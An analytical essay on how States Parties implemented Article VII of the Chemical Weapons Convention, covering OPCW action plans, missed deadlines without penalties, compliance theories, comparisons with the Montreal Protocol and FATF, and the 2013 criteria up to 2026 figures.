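Twenty-seven members had not even named an authority, including Equatorial Guinea, Papua New Guinea, Suriname and Turkmenistan, which had belonged to the Convention since the day it took effect in 1997. Mozambique, also among the 27, had just told the OPCW that a department of its foreign ministry would act as a temporary contact until the cabinet could consider a resolution. The OPCW had found that simply designating a ministry as the contact point was generally inadequate. Some of the authorities that other governments had named were provisional and had no legal powers.

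All 30 members of the Western group had reported their measures, but only 23 had laws covering all key areas. In Africa, only five of 43 members had such laws. Belgium, one of the richer countries still working on its legislation, sent the Secretariat a detailed timetable three days before the Conference opened, for passing its bill through the federal parliament and three regional ones. The Conference had asked for dated plans like this two years earlier, but Belgium's ended in June 2006, after the deadline.

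The count of 59 may be too high. The lawyers relied on governments' own answers to a questionnaire and read the laws only when they had no answers. Some of the 59 still needed detailed regulations before they could fully apply their laws. Only five members had confirmed that their laws covered soldiers and police, as Sims had urged. For the rest, the Secretariat assumed that the Convention already bound soldiers and police as agents of the state.

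Trade figures offer a rough test of whether controls worked in practice. When one member ships a scheduled chemical to another, both governments should declare the transfer. In about half the cases, only one did. Where both did, their figures differed by 20% or more about a third of the time. The OPCW noted that this had not improved since 2001.

Efforts to find undeclared factories made more progress. The Secretariat had searched public sources for chemical plants in 97 countries and sent each government a list of sites it might have to declare. Seventy-two governments then declared plants or explained why they did not need to. The other 25 were still checking, and the Secretariat thought it very likely that 12 of them would have to declare sites for the first time.

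A count of finished laws also leaves out drafts. About 50 of the 69 countries that had reported no measures had one. Côte d'Ivoire shows how long a draft can take. It sent its text to The Hague in September 2003 and hoped to submit it to parliament that December. On 7 November 2005, the day the Conference opened, the government told the OPCW that the bill had gone to parliament.

### A second duty, from the Security Council

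Six months into the plan, on 28 April 2004, the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1540, a US-led initiative. *Chemical and biological warfare* (2005), a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), records that the Council adopted it by consensus. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose duties on all UN members, including countries outside the Convention.

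The resolution covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It requires every state to pass laws that stop non-state actors, such as terrorist groups and smugglers, from making, acquiring or trafficking in these weapons, their materials and their means of delivery. States must also secure these items and police their borders.

For chemical weapons, the duties in resolution 1540 overlap with much of Article VII. Members of the OPCW had traditionally regarded the threat from non-state actors as an internal matter, to be dealt with by applying the Convention fully at home, according to *Preparing For The 4th Review Conference Of The Chemical Weapons Convention*, an article from the Indian defence institute IDSA. A single act of parliament could meet much of both sets of duties. But resolution 1540 does not oblige a state to name a National Authority for the OPCW or to declare its chemical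 industry.

The Security Council asked for reports within six months, by 28 October 2004. The journal Disarmament Diplomacy counted about 50 reports by the deadline and some 120 by June 2005. The UN had 191 members at the time. Most governments therefore missed the deadline, even though the Security Council had set it and the reports could describe measures that were only planned.

### How much credit the plan deserves

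The OPCW's plan, the resolution and the additional help from donors all acted on the same governments in the same two years. The number of complete laws rose by one in the first year and by seven in the second. By the second year the resolution was in force, the Secretariat had nearly doubled its visits and the deadline was close, so the timing alone does not show how much each contributed.

The plan's effect looks even smaller when compared with the year before it. Between October 2002 and October 2003, the number of members that had reported their measures rose by 24, and the number with complete laws rose by 12. In the two years of the plan, the increases were 11 and 8. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the remaining governments probably had the hardest task, and the 2002 questionnaire may have revealed some laws that already existed. But the totals give no sign that the plan sped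 up legislation.

The figures for individual provisions are a little more informative. If the resolution had been the main cause, criminal bans and trade controls should have spread faster than rules on declarations, which the resolution does not require. The number of members with penalties for breaking the basic ban did rise most, from 86 to 99. But the number enforcing end-user certificates, a trade control, rose only from 72 to 78, the same increase as for penalties for failing to declare, which rose from 61 to 67. The OPCW's simpler explanation for the lead of criminal bans was that governments readily understood why they needed to ban chemical weapons but often did not see why they needed the other rules.

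The case that the plan made a difference is stronger for naming a National Authority, which the Security Council resolution did not require. Fourteen of the older members named one during the plan. Some of this progress had begun before the plan, though, since 11 members notified the OPCW of an authority in the five months between the review conference and the plan's adoption.

In the three weeks before the Conference opened, nine governments sent draft laws to the Secretariat, and two (Lesotho, and Serbia and Montenegro) reported new laws. The OPCW's approaching deadline is a likelier reason for this rush than the UN's date for reports, which had passed a year earlier.

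The plan probably did most to get governments drafting laws. The Secretariat had advised on 36 draft laws by October 2003 and on 152 two years later. Some of these governments may have wanted a law because of resolution 1540 and asked the OPCW to help write it. Others had their own reasons. Dominica, which had once relied on its Biological Weapons Act, was preparing a separate bill on chemical weapons by October 2005. It mentioned the threat of terrorism, its cruise tourism and the freer movement of people that a Caribbean single market would bring.

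Donor money is harder to treat as a rival explanation, because the Conference had invited it as part of the plan. Norway also described its contribution as support for the plan. Some of the money might have come anyway, given how worried governments were about terrorism.

The OPCW concluded that its assistance could improve a country's position only if the government was determined to finish the work. By October 2005, 69 countries had not reported any measures, including 22 that the Secretariat had helped on the spot. Some of the others had not replied, and the members meeting in The Hague that November had to decide what "appropriate measures" meant for them.

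## 2005 to 2012: the deadline passes without penalties

The Conference met in The Hague from 7 to 11 November 2005. On its last day it set new dates for the governments that had missed the deadline and penalised none of them.

### Another year to comply

In the decision, published as the OPCW's *Follow-up to the Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII* (2005), members acknowledged "the success of the plan of action" and gave the remaining governments about another year. Governments without a National Authority were to name one by the Council's May 2006 session. Those without implementing laws were to report their progress by the Council's November session. They were also to draw up a plan for finishing by the next Conference, in December 2006, and tell the OPCW what difficulties they faced.

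The November deadline was for a report, so a government could meet it by describing a draft law.

If a government reported nothing, or too little, the Council was to consult it and ask it to "take measures to redress the situation". The Conference would then consider its own measures, again only "if necessary". Members also decided that states that had sent no information and had no national authority should first get help with setting one up and drafting laws. This was the closest they came to putting a condition on the OPCW's help, and they added that it did not affect any state's rights under Article X, on protection against chemical weapons, or Article XI, on trade and technology.

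The United States had asked for more urgency. In *10 Conference Of States Parties to the OPCW*, Javits (2005), the head of the US delegation, described the plan as a two-year grace period for "widespread noncompliance with fundamental treaty obligations". He said that simply extending it would have no effect on long-standing members that had not even named an authority. He wanted a time limit, steps to get the attention of the least active governments, a further grace period for those making an effort, and fair terms for new members. He did not propose a specific penalty, but he warned that if the plan lapsed without a replacement, states would have to consider other ways to ensure compliance.

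The decision included most of what Javits had publicly asked for, but it set no penalty for a government that also missed the new dates.

### What Article XII would have allowed

The Convention does provide for penalties. Its negotiators put the words "including Sanctions" in the title of Article XII, as a United Nations draft of the treaty shows. The article gives the Conference three kinds of response:

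- It may restrict or suspend a member's rights and privileges if the Council has asked that member to correct a compliance problem by a set time and the member has failed to do so.
- It may recommend collective measures to all members where prohibited activities could seriously damage the purpose of the Convention.
- It must bring cases of particular gravity to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

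Suspending a state's rights under the Convention is the only penalty that fits a failure to pass the required law well. Lacking the law does not by itself mean that a state is making or using chemical weapons, so it would be hard to justify collective measures or call the case particularly grave.

The OPCW has suspended some of Syria's rights for using chemical weapons and submitting incomplete declarations. HSToday, an American security news site, reported that in July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to complete a list of measures and decided to recommend action under Article XII if it failed. Syria did fail, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended its rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office in the OPCW's decision-making bodies.

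In 2005, members told the Council to consult governments that were slow to implement the Convention and ask them to redress the situation. This instruction was close to the wording of the first steps toward suspension in Article XII, but it left out the time limit that must expire before a member can be suspended. The Council could have added one in its requests to individual states. The Conference has never suspended a member for failing to meet Article VII.

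One obstacle to penalties was the number of members they would affect. If the Conference cannot reach consensus, it needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting. In November 2005 about two-thirds of all members lacked complete laws, so a general suspension would have needed votes from many of the governments it would punish. The Conference could have singled out the 27 members without an authority, but losing a vote may not have been much of a threat to them, since by 2003 many members had already lost theirs over unpaid contributions.

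The Convention's restrictions on trade with non-members put pressure on countries to join, but not to pass implementing laws, because the restrictions stop applying once a country joins.

### Who resisted

It is less clear who resisted firmer measures in 2005. The decision reads like a compromise. Members affirmed the OPCW's "autonomous and independent status" in the same sentence that mentions UN resolutions, perhaps because some of them did not want the OPCW to enforce Security Council resolution 1540. On the same day they adopted a decision on Article XI, which promises economic cooperation that many developing countries regard as their return for accepting the Convention's controls.

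In autumn 2007 the members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, were pressing for an action plan on Article XI and linking it to Article VII, according to a US cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* collection. In the budget talks, Iran and South Africa fought especially hard to move money into international cooperation and assistance. When the Council met during the November Conference to discuss Article VII and other matters, Iran asked it to take up Article X too, according to another cable published by Scoop. The Conference again adopted its decisions on Articles VII and XI on the same day, as the date of the OPCW's *On the Full Implementation of Article XI* (2007) shows.

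A government could bargain this way without opposing national laws. If poor countries were to accept plans and dates for obligations they found difficult, they could ask rich countries to accept the same for obligations on trade and technology.

The United States kept pressing, and in July 2006 its delegation told the Council that strong national laws were the key to the OPCW's ability to deal with terrorists, according to Scoop's *US Statement To 46th Exec. Council Of OPCW*. But the United States also needed patience from the other members. In December 2006, two days after renewing the follow-up on Article VII, the Conference gave it until 29 April 2012 to destroy its chemical weapons, five years beyond the original date. The Convention allows such extensions, but it would have been awkward to suspend a small state over a missing law at the same session.

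### The deadlines fade

In the OPCW's *Sustaining Follow-up to the Plan of Action* (2006), the Conference extended the 2005 provisions by one year and asked for more progress reports. By then the United States supported an extension.

The language became softer in 2007. According to the OPCW's *Regarding the Implementation of Article VII Obligations* (2007), governments were to name their authorities and report their steps "without further delay and, if possible," before the Council's session of March 2008. Members no longer promised to consider measures against governments that did not do this, and instead asked the Council's chair to contact them and find out what difficulties they had.

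In the OPCW's *On the Implementation of Article VII Obligations* (2008), members dropped the last remaining deadline and asked governments to report "on an ongoing basis, as appropriate". They also stopped calling action "imperative", a word they had used in 2003, 2005 and 2007.

The OPCW's 2009 decision, *On National Implementation Measures of Article VII Obligations*, kept the open-ended wording and recorded that members had "different views" on the Secretariat's latest status report. It also split the report in two, with one part covering the bans, their penalties and their reach abroad, and the other covering National Authorities, declarations and controls on industry. Members added a note that the duties in the second report "will remain obligations as such", presumably because some feared the split would make these duties look optional. The Secretariat still compiles two reports under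 this decision, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025).

The table gives the Secretariat's counts for these years.

| Date of count | States Parties | National Authority named | Article VII(5) report submitted | Laws covering all key areas | Members without complete laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2005 | 174 | 147 (84%) | 105 (60%) | 59 (34%) | 115 |
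| November 2006 | 181 | 172 (95%) | 112 (62%) | 72 (40%) | 109 |
| August 2007 | 182 | 173 (95%) | 120 (66%) | 77 (42%) | 105 |
| September 2008 | 184 | 177 (96%) | 126 (68%) | 82 (45%) | 102 |
| August 2009 | 188 | 181 (96%) | 128 (68%) | 86 (46%) | 102 |

Governments named authorities quickly. Of the 27 members without one in October 2005, 21 had named one by November 2006. Nine members still lacked one, including three that had joined only that year, according to the OPCW's *Report to the Conference of the States Parties at Its Eleventh Session* (2006). Of the other six, Cape Verde explained that elections had delayed it, and Timor-Leste had withdrawn from a training course because of a political and military crisis. Mauritania, a member since 1998, had reported in March 2005 that a committee of ministries was setting up its authority.

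Passing laws took longer. The number of members with complete laws rose by 13 in the first year after the 2005 decision, then by five, five and four in the next three years. According to the OPCW, only 88 members, or 47%, had complete laws by 2012. The total was the same as in 2011 because Morocco joined the list but the Secretariat revised its assessment of another member.

Morocco's case gives an idea of what diplomatic pressure could achieve. On 3 November 2006 an American diplomat visited the foreign ministry in Rabat to urge the government to pass its law, according to a cable published by Scoop. Morocco, a member since the Convention took effect in 1997, published the law in October 2011 and sent it to the OPCW the following June.

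The count of complete laws excludes members that improved their laws without completing them. Between October 2005 and August 2009, the number of members with penalties for failing to declare rose from 67 to 103, and the number enforcing end-user certificates rose from 78 to 111. The OPCW explained in 2007 that governments with limited means were legislating first in the areas that mattered most to them.

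A smaller share of governments also replied to the OPCW as the wording softened. In the year after the 2005 decision, 62 of the 69 governments that had reported no laws or measures told the Secretariat what steps they were taking. After the 2007 decision, which covered all members without complete laws, 33 of 106 had not replied about ten months later. The OPCW's *Report to the Conference of the States Parties at Its Thirteenth Session* (2008) printed their names in bold. In July 2008 the chair of the Council wrote to eight governments that had not named an authority, or had reported no steps since 2005, to ask about their difficulties. The two groups of governments differ, so the wording may not be the only reason for the drop.

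### Two theories of why states break treaties

Scholars disagree about why governments fail to keep treaties. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes set out the managerial view in *On Compliance* (1993), and their first premise is that governments usually intend to keep the treaties they join. A government helps to negotiate the terms and joins if they suit it. Its officials then follow the rules routinely, because reconsidering every duty would take a lot of work and because they feel bound by the law.

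If this is right, most breaches are not deliberate. Chayes and Chayes gave three other causes: unclear treaty language, a lack of capacity, and the time it takes to change a country's laws and practices. Their second premise was that few treaties authorise penalties, members rarely use them, and penalties also hurt the countries that impose them. They concluded that treaty bodies should collect reports, discuss the reasons for delay, clarify the rules and help governments that lack the means.

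George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom defended the enforcement view in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that states keep most of their treaties but thought this proved little, because states often sign treaties that require hardly any change. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In a deeper treaty, a state has more to gain from breaking the rules while others keep them, so the penalty has to be large enough to cancel that gain.

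In a simple model, a government saves an amount b by not passing a law and expects a penalty of size s with probability p. Unless it wants the law for its own reasons, it passes the law only if p × s is greater than b, and for Article VII p was close to zero.

Both views imply that governments will name an office well before they pass a law. On the managerial view, this is because a law takes more time and skill, while on the enforcement view it is because a law is more burdensome, since it uses parliamentary time and imposes duties on companies. In 2009, 96% of members had an authority and 46% had complete laws. This large gap is consistent with both views, so it does not show which one is right.

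If the managerial view is right, the governments that are late should mostly be poor, unstable or new members, and help should get them to act. If the enforcement view is right, rich countries should also be late wherever a law seems more trouble than it is worth, and help should work only for governments that already want the law.

### What the OPCW's figures suggest

The explanations governments gave the OPCW mostly fit the managerial view. The OPCW listed a shortage of experienced drafters, wars, elections that forced ministries to start again, and parliaments with too many other bills. Afghanistan reported in September 2006 that security had taken up most of its new parliament's time. In 2005 African members were also much less likely than Western ones to have complete laws.

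But these were the governments' own explanations, and a shortage of drafters cannot explain many of the later delays. In November 2006, 56 of the 69 governments with no reported laws or measures had a draft, a proposed text from the Secretariat, or on-site help that led to one. In August 2009, 43 of the 60 governments with no reported laws or measures said they had a draft, according to the OPCW's *Report to the Conference of the States Parties at Its Fourteenth Session* (2009). Most of them were past the stage at which outside lawyers are most useful and needed ministers and members of parliament to find time for the bill.

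Portugal, for example, had the expertise to draft the laws. It ran training courses for other Portuguese-speaking countries in 2005 and 2006, and Timor-Leste received Portugal's draft law as a model. But Portugal did not report complete legislation until the year to September 2008, when Turkey and Qatar also did. Low priority explains the delay in countries like these better than incapacity does.

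Chayes and Chayes thought it might be fair to hold a state accountable for failing to take the formal legislative steps that a treaty requires. They were more forgiving of failures in running a regulatory system, because that takes money, technical judgement and a capable bureaucracy. By that standard, a state that has not passed the required law has less excuse than one whose National Authority is weak.

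Between 2005 and 2009 the number of members with complete laws rose by 27, although none of them faced a penalty. This is also some evidence against the view that implementation depends on enforcement. A defender of that view could answer that these governments wanted the laws anyway or found them easy to pass. But if a law is easy to pass, a little attention may be enough, and the OPCW would not need a severe penalty.

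Progress was fastest in the year when the Conference had set firm dates and promised to look again at the states that missed them. That year also brought the closest questioning and a good deal of help, which are managerial tools, so the faster progress is not clear evidence for enforcement. Progress would probably have slowed afterwards in any case, because the governments with the fewest obstacles finished first.

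The enforcement view is also harder to apply here than in a trade dispute, where a country can respond to a broken promise by breaking the same promise. No government would repeal its own ban on chemical weapons because another had failed to pass one. Members would have to agree on some other penalty for failing to pass the required laws.

The OPCW never tested the enforcement view, because it never imposed a penalty. It also did not fully test the managerial view. In 2009 it warned that without regular contact, governments could easily lose their progress and might have to start again. It offered workshops, visits and comments on drafts, but no lasting funding for National Authorities.

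### Ozone offices and the fund that pays for them

The members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, did provide such an income. In 1990 they agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which rich members finance to help developing countries comply. The fund pays for factory conversions and for national ozone offices. More than 140 developing countries have received grants for their offices.

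A government applies for the money, usually through a UN agency. The fund's executive committee, where developed and developing countries have seven seats each, approves each grant for a few years at a time. The grant helps pay for staff and running costs. The ozone officer collects import figures, helps run the licensing of imports, reports to the treaty's secretariat and prepares further projects for the fund to finance. The government therefore has a reason to keep the office open, since those projects bring in money for local industry.

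The grants are small. The minimum for an office was 42,500 dollars a year from 2015, and the committee raised it to 60,000 in 2022. For comparison, Norway's whole contribution to the OPCW's action plan was 77,500 euros. To qualify for the minimum, the fund required a small country to have a full-time ozone officer and a licensing system for imports, so the grant supported both the office and the rules the office had to apply.

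This is the best evidence for the managerial view, but the Protocol did not rely on funding alone. It also restricts trade in these chemicals with countries outside it, and its members can suspend the rights of a country that breaks the rules, including its access to the fund. When Russia could not meet its targets in 1995, the members combined restrictions on its exports with support for international funding.

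Other differences make it hard to tell what the grants achieved by themselves. Almost every developing country received one, so there is no good comparison group of unfunded countries. Manufacturers had developed substitutes for many of the banned chemicals, which made the rules cheaper to follow. Every country has refrigerators and air conditioners, so even the smallest ozone office has something to regulate. In a country with no chemical industry, an official paid to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention might have little to do once the law had passed.

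### Money laundering and the cost of being on a list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) relies more on pressure. The G7 founded it in 1989, and it sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It is not a treaty organisation and cannot fine a country. In 2000 and 2001 it publicly listed 23 countries and territories as uncooperative. It removed the last of them, Myanmar, in October 2006, a few weeks before the OPCW's second deadline for passing laws.

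The Philippines was on the FATF's first list, in June 2000. The FATF threatened further measures if the country did not pass an adequate law by 30 September 2001, and the president signed a law on 29 September. The FATF found it too weak, so the Philippines strengthened it in March 2003, again shortly before a deadline, and came off the list in 2005. The Philippines was also an original member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it did not pass a comprehensive law on chemical weapons until 2025. A lack of legal drafters cannot explain such a large difference.

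Under the FATF's present procedure, experts from other countries first visit a country and examine its laws and how well they work. A country with poor results normally gets a year to improve. If it does not, the FATF may put it on a public "grey list", with an action plan and deadlines. Foreign banks then tend to check its payments more closely, charge more or close accounts. To leave the list, the country must complete the plan, and assessors must confirm this on another visit.

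Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. They studied 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. The evidence on the earlier lists is weaker. The economist Robert Kudrle looked at tax havens in 2009 and found no consistent effect on their banking business. The OPCW's bold type in 2008 also identified the governments that had not replied, but it gave banks and companies no reason to treat those countries differently.

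The FATF's figures for laws are better than the OPCW's. In 2022 it reported that 76% of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. It also found that most of them were much less effective at preventing financial crime in practice. So a listing can push a parliament to pass a law without ensuring that officials apply it.

The effect of FATF listing, like that of the ozone fund, is hard to isolate. The FATF lists countries because their controls are weak, and some would have improved them anyway. Investors may leave a listed country because of corruption or a crisis that also contributed to the listing. The Philippines enacted its 2001 law 18 days after the 11 September attacks, when governments everywhere were under pressure to stop terrorist financing. Listed countries also receive advice and a detailed plan, which is the kind of help a managerial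 theorist would recommend.

The two comparisons suggest that the OPCW lacked two things that had helped elsewhere, a steady income for national offices and consequences for states that left their laws unfinished. They do not show that either money or pressure is enough alone. The income would have been easier to copy. The FATF's lists work largely because banks have their own reasons to avoid risky customers, and few businesses have a similar reason to avoid a country that lacks a law on chemical weapons.

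## The 2013 criteria and what the figures since then show

By March 2026, 131 of the 193 States Parties had reported laws covering all of the agreed legal minimum. Another 36 had laws covering part of it. The remaining 26 had either reported having no law yet or sent no information about one. The OPCW (2026) published these figures in *Status of the OPCW's Contribution to Global Anti-Terrorism Efforts*, which describes a "significant global legal gap".

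This minimum dates from 2013, and the change of criteria that year makes the long-term record harder to interpret. The number of members with complete laws rose from 88 in 2012 to 107 in 2013 under the new criteria.

### Why members replaced the old test

The OPCW explains the change briefly, saying that members considered the old criteria "obsolete and ineffective". Those criteria required every country's law to punish companies that failed to declare their activities, so a country with no chemical plants could fall short for lacking a rule that would apply to hardly anyone there.

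The OPCW adds that the new criteria helped it move from "one-size-fits-all" to "tailor-made" assistance. The complaint was probably that the Secretariat could learn too little from the old count about what each country still needed. At their review conference in April 2013, members also asked for a yearly assessment of national laws so they could track progress and direct help where it was needed.

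The new criteria separate what every member needs from what only some members need. The seven initial measures are the minimum for a country with neither chemical weapons nor a declarable plant. The table shows how many members had each measure fully in place in July 2025. Where the Secretariat counts several provisions under one heading, the table gives the lowest and highest figures.

| Initial measure | What the country has to do | Members, July 2025 |
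|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Define chemical weapons, toxic chemicals, precursors and permitted purposes as the Convention does | 139 to 148 |
| Control of chemicals | Restrict toxic chemicals to permitted purposes and make traders report imports and exports of scheduled chemicals | 133 to 136 |
| Prohibitions | Ban people and companies from doing what the Convention forbids to states | 140 to 153 |
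| Penalties | Punish breaches of those bans | 139 to 150 |
| Reach abroad | Apply the penal law to the country's nationals everywhere | 132 |
| Basis for regulations | Let ministries issue the detailed rules that the law needs | 142 |
| National Authority | Name or create one | 192 |

The most basic provisions are the most common. In July 2025, 153 members fully banned the activities listed in Article I, and 150 fully punished them. Fewer had adopted the bans that depend on the schedules, such as the one on exporting Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members without an end-user certificate. The least common of the seven provisions is the extension of penal law to nationals in other countries, which only 132 members had fully adopted. At least 18 members therefore punish chemical weapons offences without fully extending their penal law abroad, and their citizens could commit the offence in another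 country and perhaps escape trial at home.

The additional measures apply to members with declarable plants or chemical weapons, and which of them a country needs depends on what it has. For a country with industry, the law or regulations must enable the government to:

- collect the information for its first declaration of industrial sites and for its declarations of plants that make discrete organic chemicals
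- license any plant that produces Schedule 1 chemicals
- obtain figures on the production of scheduled chemicals and, for Schedule 2, on their processing and consumption
- get OPCW inspectors into a site and make its staff cooperate, including during a challenge inspection, which one member can request on another's territory
- protect confidential information.

### Classifying two imaginary countries

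Suppose an island state has no chemical plants. An article in its penal code punishes anyone, including citizens abroad, who makes, keeps, transfers or uses a chemical weapon or helps others to do so. The foreign ministry serves as the National Authority.

The Secretariat would check the country's laws against the seven measures. The country has a national authority, and its penal law applies to acts committed abroad. The penal code bans and punishes the acts in Article I but doesn't cover exports of scheduled chemicals, so the country has only part of the prohibitions and penalties. The definitions require some judgement because a general penal code often has no room for a treaty's definitions. The Secretariat therefore asks the government how its courts would understand the terms, and it may accept another law that makes treaty definitions apply domestically. No law requires traders to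 report the scheduled chemicals they import, and no minister has the power to issue regulations on the subject. The Secretariat would therefore place the country in the middle category, for countries whose laws cover some of the initial measures.

A short act could fix all this by restricting the trade, making importers report and letting the minister issue regulations. The country would then have all the initial measures, and it would need no additional measures because it has no plants.

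Suppose a country has one declarable plant, which makes 500 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year, well above the 200-tonne threshold for OPCW inspections. The country's chemical weapons act covers all seven initial measures and requires the company to report its production, but it neither requires the company to admit inspectors nor protects its trade secrets.

This country would be in both of the main totals even though its government had no legal power to get an inspector into its only declarable plant. It belongs in the top category because the initial measures do not include access for inspectors, and it would be in the Secretariat's overall figure for additional measures because that figure includes every member with "one or more" of them.

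The real total for additional measures, 126 in July 2025, also includes some members that have not reported any declarable plants and leaves out some that have plants but have reported no measures. Dividing 126 by the number of countries with a chemical industry would therefore not give the share that have the laws they need. The figures for single provisions are more useful. In July 2025, 118 members had full rules on access for inspectors, and another 12 had partial ones.

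### Two more countries a year

The most detailed figures are for 31 July 2025. The table compares them with the figures for 2013 and 2024, and with the three that the OPCW updated in March 2026. The 2013 membership is the sum of that year's three categories, and "any legislation" in 2026 is the sum of the first two.

| | 2013 | July 2024 | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States Parties | 189 | 193 | 193 | 193 |
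| All initial measures | 107 (57%) | 128 (66%) | 130 (67%) | 131 (68%) |
| Some initial measures | 35 (19%) | 36 (19%) | 36 (19%) | 36 (19%) |
| No legislation, or no information | 47 (25%) | 29 (15%) | 27 (14%) | 26 (13%) |
| Any legislation | 142 (75%) | 164 (85%) | 166 (86%) | 167 (87%) |
| At least one additional measure | 93 | 125 | 126 | |
| Article VII(5) submission received | 148 | 183 | 184 | |
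| Text of some or all laws received | 130 | 157 | 159 | |

The middle category has barely changed in size since 2013 because roughly as many countries entered it by passing a first, partial law as left it by completing theirs. A country can also move directly from the bottom category to the top. The Marshall Islands had no implementing law in July 2025 and adopted one that September, which fits the table's latest change, with one more country at the top and one fewer at the bottom.

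The number of members with all the initial measures rose by 23 in the twelve years to July 2025, or slightly fewer than two a year. At that pace, the other 63 would take about 33 years to finish, until around 2058.

This is a poor forecast because the yearly numbers are so small that one or two governments change the answer. The remaining 63 countries would take until 2088 at one a year, and until about 2041 at four a year. Of the 27 governments without a law in July 2025, 25 had told the Secretariat about a draft, so several could finish soon. But some governments said their drafts had been stuck for years, and the remaining countries may well be the hardest cases.

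The projection also counts each new entry as a new law, although a country can pass a law well before it is entered. Samoa moved from partial to complete in the year to July 2025, and the OPCW partly credited better communication with governments in the Pacific. Members could also change the test again, and the count might then jump as it did in 2013.

The OPCW calls the progress since 2013 substantial, which is true of some individual provisions. The number of members with a full definition of toxic chemicals rose from 94 to 143. But complete laws have spread much more slowly than after the missed deadline of 2005, when the number of members with them rose by 27 in four years. The slowdown began before the 2013 criteria, as the count under the old criteria rose only from 86 to 88 between 2009 and 2012.

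### Why 33% and 67% are not the same measurement

In October 2003, 51 of 154 members (33%) had laws covering all the key areas. In July 2025, 130 of 193 (67%) had laws covering all the initial measures. The Secretariat used different tests in the two years, so these figures do not show that the share doubled.

The newer test is harder to pass in some ways, because a country now needs a National Authority and a legal basis for regulations, and must define other terms besides "chemical weapons". But it is easier in one way, since the rules on declaring industrial sites have moved to the additional measures and no longer affect a country's place in the main count.

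The new criteria seem to have made the test easier overall. The total rose by 79 between 2003 and 2025, including a rise of 19 between the 2012 and 2013 counts. A few governments may have passed laws in that interval, but the previous count had shown no net increase, so most of the 19 were probably added because of the new criteria.

A fairer comparison uses a single provision whose meaning has stayed much the same. In October 2003, 86 members (56%) had penalties for breaking the basic ban on chemical weapons. In July 2025, 150 (78%) did. This is solid progress over 22 years, but 43 members had still not reported full penalties.

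### How the Secretariat learns what the laws contain

The figures come mainly from governments' own reports. On 17 March 2025 the Secretariat sent every member a diplomatic note with two forms, one for the initial measures and one for the additional measures. By the end of July it had 136 replies. For the other 57 members it generally kept the status from earlier reports.

The Secretariat has had to carry forward many more entries in other years. Only 53 governments replied in 2014 and 53 in 2015, so each year it had no new reply from more than two-thirds of the members. The number of replies rose to 130 in 2018, fell to about 105 a year from 2020 to 2022 and reached a record 140 in 2024. Each year's count therefore mixes new information with entries that may be several years old. If a country weakened its law and did not report the change, its entry could stay the same.

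The Secretariat most needs replies from the members without a reported law, but only nine of those 27 answered the 2025 note, compared with 127 of the other 166. Some of the governments that did not reply may have passed a law without reporting it, which would make the gap look larger than it is. Others may have let a draft lapse. The Secretariat did hear in 2025 from three of the four governments that had not yet begun a draft in 2024.

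Even governments that reply may lack a full overview of their own laws on the subject, as a number of members have told the Secretariat. A ministry may change a regulation without informing the National Authority, and an official who knew the history may have moved to another job. In 2025 some governments reported fewer measures than they had the year before. The Secretariat asked them to check, and some then amended their answers. An online platform available since 2020 shows governments their earlier answers, which makes such contradictions easier to find, but 60% of the replies in 2025 came by other means.

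The older figures contain contradictions too. In 2013 the Secretariat placed 107 members in the top category but recorded only 95 with a legal basis for regulations, one of the seven measures required for that category. At least 12 members were therefore in the top category without a recorded basis for regulations. By 2025 the figure for regulations had risen to 142 and the contradiction had disappeared. Some of that rise is probably due to better record-keeping rather than new law.

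The count of members with rules for their first industrial declarations was 177 in 2013, even though only 142 members had reported any implementing legislation. It may have included governments that had submitted a declaration without a law to support it. The count had fallen to 160 by 2024 and was 159 in 2025, but this does not mean that 18 countries repealed their rules.

The Secretariat can check some answers against the laws themselves. By July 2025, 166 members had reported legislation, but only 159 had sent the text of some or all of their measures, so the Secretariat counted at least seven members as having legislation without having received any text from them. The Article VII(5) submissions from 184 members are weaker evidence, since some may only describe measures that a government has yet to adopt.

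The figure of 192 National Authorities is the closest to full compliance but the least informative. In July 2025 Somalia was the only member that had not named one. Syria had an authority but no reported implementing law. In January 2026, OPCW staff went to a site near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might count as chemical weapons. According to the OPCW, officials of the Syrian National Authority told them on arrival that the cylinders were gone and that they did not know where. The Syrian authorities later explained that someone had removed the cylinders in December and had reportedly destroyed them at a local scrapyard, and they opened an investigation. Syria is an extreme case, with a new government and the remains of a secret weapons programme, but its authority counts towards the 192 in the same way as Britain's.

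### New nerve agents and old lists

A country with a complete law can also fall behind when the treaty's lists of chemicals change. On 27 November 2019 the Conference approved two sets of changes to Schedule 1. The additions included Novichok nerve agents, one of which had poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, the year before.

The Convention has a quick procedure for such changes that does not require governments to ratify them. The changes take effect for all States Parties 180 days after the Director-General gives notice. The Director-General gave notice on 10 December 2019, so these changes became binding on 7 June 2020.

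Their effect on a company or laboratory depends on how national law refers to the schedules. When the OPCW reviewed its members' laws after the decision, it found at least four methods:

- The act itself reproduces the schedules in an annex. Parliament then normally has to amend the act, unless it has given a minister the power to change the annex.
- Regulations or administrative directives contain the schedules. A ministry can usually amend these without going back to parliament, but someone still has to do it.
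- The chemicals appear on a national control list, which may also cover dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses. The office that keeps the list has to add the new entries.
- The law refers directly to the schedules in the Convention, without copying them.

Only a direct reference to the schedules can update automatically, and whether it does depends on the law's wording and the country's constitution. A law that refers to the schedules "as amended from time to time" follows the treaty without further action. If it refers to the schedules as they stood when parliament passed the law, it does not cover the new chemicals. In some legal systems, a decision taken in The Hague may also be unable to widen a domestic criminal offence until a national body has approved or published it.

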